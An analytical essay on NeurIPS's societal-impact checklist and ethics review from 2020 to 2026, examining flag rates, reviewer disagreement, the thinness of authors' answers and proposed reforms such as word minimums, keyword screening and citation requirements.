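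Jinnath and Zhao assessed the justifications for "no" answers across the whole checklist and classed 44.9% of them as inadequate. A justification counted as adequate if it had more than ten words, and as inadequate if it was shorter or empty. They acknowledge the problem with this test, which is that a long, evasive answer passes while "We prove a theorem and release nothing" fails, even though it tells the reader what she needs to know. The empty justifications are better evidence of box-ticking, and the question on risks had the highest share of them, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers.

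Some authors also carelessly contradicted themselves, for example by answering that they had used no datasets, code or models and then that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao give the rate as 6% of all checklists in their abstract, but in the body as 15.5% for the main track (281 papers) and 18.1% for the other, which cannot average to 6%. The higher figures are more credible because they come with a breakdown by section. None of the main-track contradictions in that breakdown involved the section containing the risk question, so they are evidence about how attentively authors filled in the form as a whole.

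As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, these authors were aware that their answers would become public. Most of them still did not report a discussion of risks. Publicity may have led more of them to do so, but determining whether it did would require a similar count from a year when the answers stayed private.

The 53% figure from EMNLP can't be assumed to hold for NeurIPS. The EMNLP question covers only risks, while the NeurIPS template also covers benefits, which most authors are happier to write about. NeurIPS also tells authors that "yes" is generally preferable. Both differences would tend to increase "yes" answers at NeurIPS without necessarily making authors think more about harm.

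### Safeguards and actual releases

All this research is about what authors write. No known study links the safeguards question to how authors released their models or data. The closest evidence is the handful of mitigations that Liu and colleagues found in the 2021 papers, but that year's checklist didn't yet include the question. In 2021, Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing about impacts had changed anyone's research. They suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's work.

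Releases should be easier to study than research agendas because they leave a public record. A researcher could take the papers with a "yes" on the safeguards question, look up each model or dataset, and check whether the promised access restriction or filter exists.

Showing that the question caused the restriction would be harder. Companies and universities have other reasons for limiting access, including commercial and legal ones. The researcher would need a comparison, such as similar releases by teams that never submitted to NeurIPS, or earlier releases by the same teams.

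## Whether a poor answer has consequences

NeurIPS rejects a paper with no checklist before review, but sends a paper with poor answers to reviewers like any other, and its guidance on what they should do is inconsistent. In the paper template, NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. In the 2026 handbook, it only invites reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist. It adds that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that reviewers should reward authors for being open about harms, not punish them. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines on judging a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality mention neither the checklist nor societal harm.

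A reviewer who objects to a poor answer can say so on the review form, which has a box for whether the authors have adequately addressed the "limitations and implications" of their work. The reviewer can also lower the paper's score. On the six-point scale, the top two grades are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and NeurIPS gives unaddressed ethical considerations as an example of a reason for the lowest grade. The reviewer can instead flag the paper for ethics review, in which case NeurIPS asks the reviewer not to lower the score until the ethics reviewers have reported.

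The toughest rule is in a note at the end of the form, where NeurIPS gives a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications" (the harmful uses of a method with legitimate ones) as an example of a clear ethics concern that needs no specialist. The reviewer should take the concern to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, and they can ask for a revision or reject the paper. So failing to discuss misuse can get a paper rejected in 2026, although an honest "no" on the checklist usually shouldn't. NeurIPS doesn't explain how to treat a paper that leaves out the discussion and honestly answers "no".

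Reviewers may also miss a good answer. Authors can put their discussion of harms in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read.

### Ethics review from 2020 to 2023

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020, and sources disagree about whether it could lead to rejection that year. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. But according to the program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but an ethics flag, and the chairs rejected four of them "because of ethical considerations". The call for papers had warned authors of this possibility, in a passage that Ofer (2020) quoted on the forum LessWrong.

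The confusion may come from the narrower promise NeurIPS made in 2020, that it would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement. The *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) required reviewers to mark whether the statement was adequate and included a separate question about ethical concerns with the research itself.

A poor statement could still have consequences. The chairs accepted seven of the 13 papers conditionally. Some of those authors had to revise their broader impact section thoroughly and discuss risks and mitigations more clearly. Others had to change the work, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

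| Year | Papers | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 forwarded | About 0.1% | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 265 flagged | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 474 flagged | 4.37% | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 flagged | 3.77% | Not given |

The jump after 2020 is partly due to a change in what the organisers counted. In 2020 they sent ethics reviewers only the flagged papers with a good chance of acceptance, while in 2021 they sent every flagged paper. For 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers, but NeurIPS (2023) later put the number at 474 without explaining the difference.

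The flag rate fell between 2022 and 2023. Most of the drop came from the datasets and benchmarks track, where the rate went from 25% to 11%, while in the main track it barely moved, from 3.48% to 3.20%. The 2023 ethics chairs took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That is possible, but reviewers may instead have raised fewer false alarms, since Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 dataset papers they counted as flagged in 2022.

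Most flags have little to do with the broader impacts question. The closest category is inappropriate applications and impact, for which reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers in 2023, or 0.6% of submissions. Other categories include plagiarism, copyright and consent.

Whether a paper gets flagged also depends heavily on who reads it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer. That year NeurIPS also had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The chairs later searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged.

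When two specialist ethics reviewers read the same paper, they too disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it had an ethical issue. In about a third, neither saw one. The reviewers also found the checklist of limited help, because its pointers to sections of the paper "were not enough" to judge whether the authors had reflected properly, and they didn't have time to read the whole paper.

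### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in 66.7% of the reviews and removing something in 6.3%. In a separate count, reviewers recommended steps towards mitigation in 27.1% of the reviews, although this sometimes meant only writing more about possible defences.

Many of these requests were easy to meet. One ethics reviewer told a team with no impact statement that it could add a discussion to the conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". A few reviewers asked for larger changes. One wanted a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive. Another asked a team to remove a dataset called 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn. The team agreed and explained that it had used the dataset because an earlier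 paper had.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. This is encouraging, but the sample is skewed towards successful papers, because it covers every accepted paper that went through ethics review, while the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. Bengio and colleagues report that authors replied to only 31% of all 452 ethics reviews that year. Being open to suggestions also doesn't show that authors revised their papers. Only conditionally accepted papers were checked, before final acceptance, for the changes the ethics reviewers had asked for.

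The missing reviews also make it hard to tell how much an ethics review can hurt a paper's chances. The chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. But area chairs read the ethics reviews along with the technical ones, and an unfavorable ethics review might have led them to reject a borderline paper without anyone recording the reason as ethical.

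### The argument that most answers will be thin

The critics' case can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A thin answer costs the authors nothing.
2. Reviewers seldom act on one.
3. Authors economise on whatever nobody rewards.
4. Therefore, most answers will be thin.

Prunkl and colleagues predicted much the same in 2021. They argued that authors facing a deadline would work on the paper rather than the impact statement, especially if the statement had little effect on acceptance.

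A poor answer can have consequences, but the risk is tiny. Some authors in 2020 had to rewrite theirs, and the 2026 rules allow rejection for ignoring dual use. In 2021, the chairs imposed conditions on eight papers and rejected one, out of 9,122 submissions. Those nine cases are about one in a thousand submissions, and they include problems with data and consent that are unrelated to a badly written paragraph. Authors whose answers are challenged can usually fix the problem by adding text, so it makes sense for them to write little at first and expand it if anyone complains.

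In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. This gap isn't good evidence of a penalty, because reviewers flagged some papers for poor presentation or plagiarism, and those papers would have struggled to get in anyway.

The flag rates suggest that reviewers seldom act on poor answers, but those rates leave out complaints in ordinary reviews. A reviewer can respond to a poor answer by writing "please discuss surveillance" in the limitations box, without flagging the paper. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so someone could count these comments. Until then, the premise that reviewers seldom act is plausible but unproven.

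Indirect evidence comes from language processing, where Jinnath and Zhao compared the checklists in EMNLP's main track with those in Findings, which is easier to get into. Authors answered "yes" to 57.8% of items in the main track and 55.5% in Findings. If reviewers gave the answers much weight, one might expect a larger gap. But Jinnath and Zhao also cite Magnusson and colleagues' (2023) study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. That study covered a reproducibility checklist, and the correlation may arise because careful researchers write better papers and also have more to report. Even so, an author who heard about the result would learn to answer "yes", but not necessarily to write a better discussion.

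Many authors limit the effort they put into discussing societal impact. Most respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent less than two hours on the 2020 statement, and most papers omitted the subject once the separate section became optional. But a third of the papers accepted in 2021 still discussed it, although leaving it out was not grounds for rejection. Some researchers evidently care about the subject, or about their colleagues' opinion of them.

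The premises therefore describe the average author fairly well, and the conclusion fits what researchers have found in the statements. But some authors write little because they lack guidance, as the British nanoscience applicants did, and a paper on pure theory may need only one sentence. Penalties would mostly frighten authors who lack training and would not help theorists who have nothing more to say.

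### The case for a lenient process

The organisers always meant ethics review to be, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "educational, not prohibitive". In 2021 they assigned ethics reviewers even to papers with little chance of acceptance, so that those authors could use the advice in later work. NeurIPS's 2023 advice to reviewers likewise described feedback as the main goal and reserved rejection for gross violations. On this view, authors' agreement to revise is better evidence of whether the process works than the number of rejections.

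If the aim is education, however, it matters how many authors it reaches. Ethics reviewers see only 3% or 4% of submissions, so most authors learn from the checklist alone. In 2021, authors replied to fewer than a third of the ethics reviews.

Supporters also worry that penalties would discourage candour. Luccioni and colleagues wanted norms that "guide and educate" about potential harms and dual uses, without penalties for researchers whose work is technically important. The worry is reasonable if reviewers penalise authors for the harms they admit to. An author who mentions surveillance may be flagged when a less forthcoming author would not be. The worry has much less force if the penalty is for leaving out an obvious harm, since candour is then the safe choice. But reviewers would have to agree on which harms are obvious, and the 2021 figures suggest that they often wouldn't.

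### Whether adoption elsewhere shows a norm

Other venues have adopted similar requirements, which supporters could take as a sign that a norm is spreading, but some of this is plainly copying. Hullman quotes an ICML rule requiring a statement of a paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". NeurIPS had used the same words in 2020 and had since dropped the separate statement. ICML also supplied stock text for authors with little to say, stating that their work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". But it advised them to consider saying more, because the statement would be visible if anyone later flagged the paper for ethics review.

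The ACL conferences copied the NeurIPS checklist more selectively. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* allows "no" answers as freely as the NeurIPS list does, but its organisers added a threat to reject, before review, submissions that "systematically fail" to justify their answers or point to a relevant section. Still, 213 of the 2,074 "no" answers that Jinnath and Zhao examined in EMNLP's main track had an empty justification, all in accepted papers. Perhaps the organisers don't count one or two blanks in a submission as a systematic failure.

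Adoption shows that conference organisers think authors should discuss harms. But a norm depends on what researchers expect of one another, and adoption is little evidence of that. At EMNLP, most authors did not report discussing risks even when asked. So far this looks more like a copied form than a shared norm, though organisers' rules could help create a norm over time.

A more promising sign comes from outside the conferences. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. These reviews help decide which projects are approved, so they can influence research before it is finished. However, the institutions adopted ethics review rather than the two checklist questions, and Luccioni and colleagues don't say whether any project changed as a result.

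### Proposed reforms

Prunkl and colleagues proposed several remedies but also listed ways a requirement could do damage. Authors might believe that a paragraph can settle a hard question, or resent the whole subject. Readers might feel safer than they should if a statement leaves out the main risk. The field might also split along political lines. A reform that makes statements longer but no better could worsen most of these problems.

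Their most direct remedy is to make impact statements part of peer review, possibly with rejection for unsatisfactory ones, so that a thin answer would have consequences. This could fail because reviewers disagree so much. The outcome would then depend heavily on who reviewed the paper, and authors might respond with safe, familiar text. Prunkl and colleagues describe a milder option. In 2015 the committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, accepted a paper whose authors had tested internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their consent, but published it with a statement of the committee's ethical concerns at the top. A public note like this would do some harm to authors' reputations but still let them publish. It would work better for a few serious cases than for hundreds of dull paragraphs.

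Prunkl and colleagues also suggested bringing in outside experts, so that somebody would act on poor answers. The obstacle is finding enough of them. In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who handled four or five papers each. At that rate, giving every submission two ethics reviews would have taken about 4,000 reviewers.

Awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging people to cite them would instead give authors a reason to put effort into writing them. Prizes cost little and involve no punishment, but they would probably attract people who already take the subject seriously. Better guidance and training would help authors who don't know what to write, though Prunkl and colleagues acknowledge that overly prescriptive guidance can produce boilerplate.

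Hullman proposed in 2024 that authors discuss impacts in the related work section by citing existing critical research instead of speculating. Reviewers already complain when a paper ignores relevant literature, so they would be more likely to act on an omission. Authors also often write the related work section early, when they might still adjust the project. A commenter on her post predicted "citation manufacturing", in which authors would paste in the same few critical papers regardless of quality and critics would rush to write the one that everybody cites. Hullman conceded that the change could create extra work and an industry of its own, but thought authors could still decline to discuss impacts if their paper was low-risk. The commenter's prediction seems likely to come true for routine papers. For a paper on face recognition, which has a large critical literature, readers would learn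 more from even a copied citation than from a sentence about possible misuse.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count and a ban on empty justifications. Software could enforce both, so a poor answer would take authors slightly more effort, and reviewers would have no extra work. But a minimum length encourages padding, and authors can satisfy the ban by typing "not applicable to our work". The one-sentence denial from Dupuis and colleagues already meets the NeurIPS template's length requirement.

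They also propose that reviewers look harder at the answer on risks, especially when the paper itself doesn't discuss any. This would change what reviewers do, which matters more than the length of the answer. It would fail if NeurIPS asked for it on every paper, because reviewers are already short of time and most papers pose little risk. To narrow the task, Bengio and colleagues suggested searching submissions early for topics that often cause trouble, such as surveillance or voice cloning, and automatically sending those papers to ethics review. A keyword search would miss risks that nobody has thought of yet, but it would make scrutiny depend less on which reviewer a paper gets. The chairs could then use conditional acceptance to check that authors had made the changes they promised.
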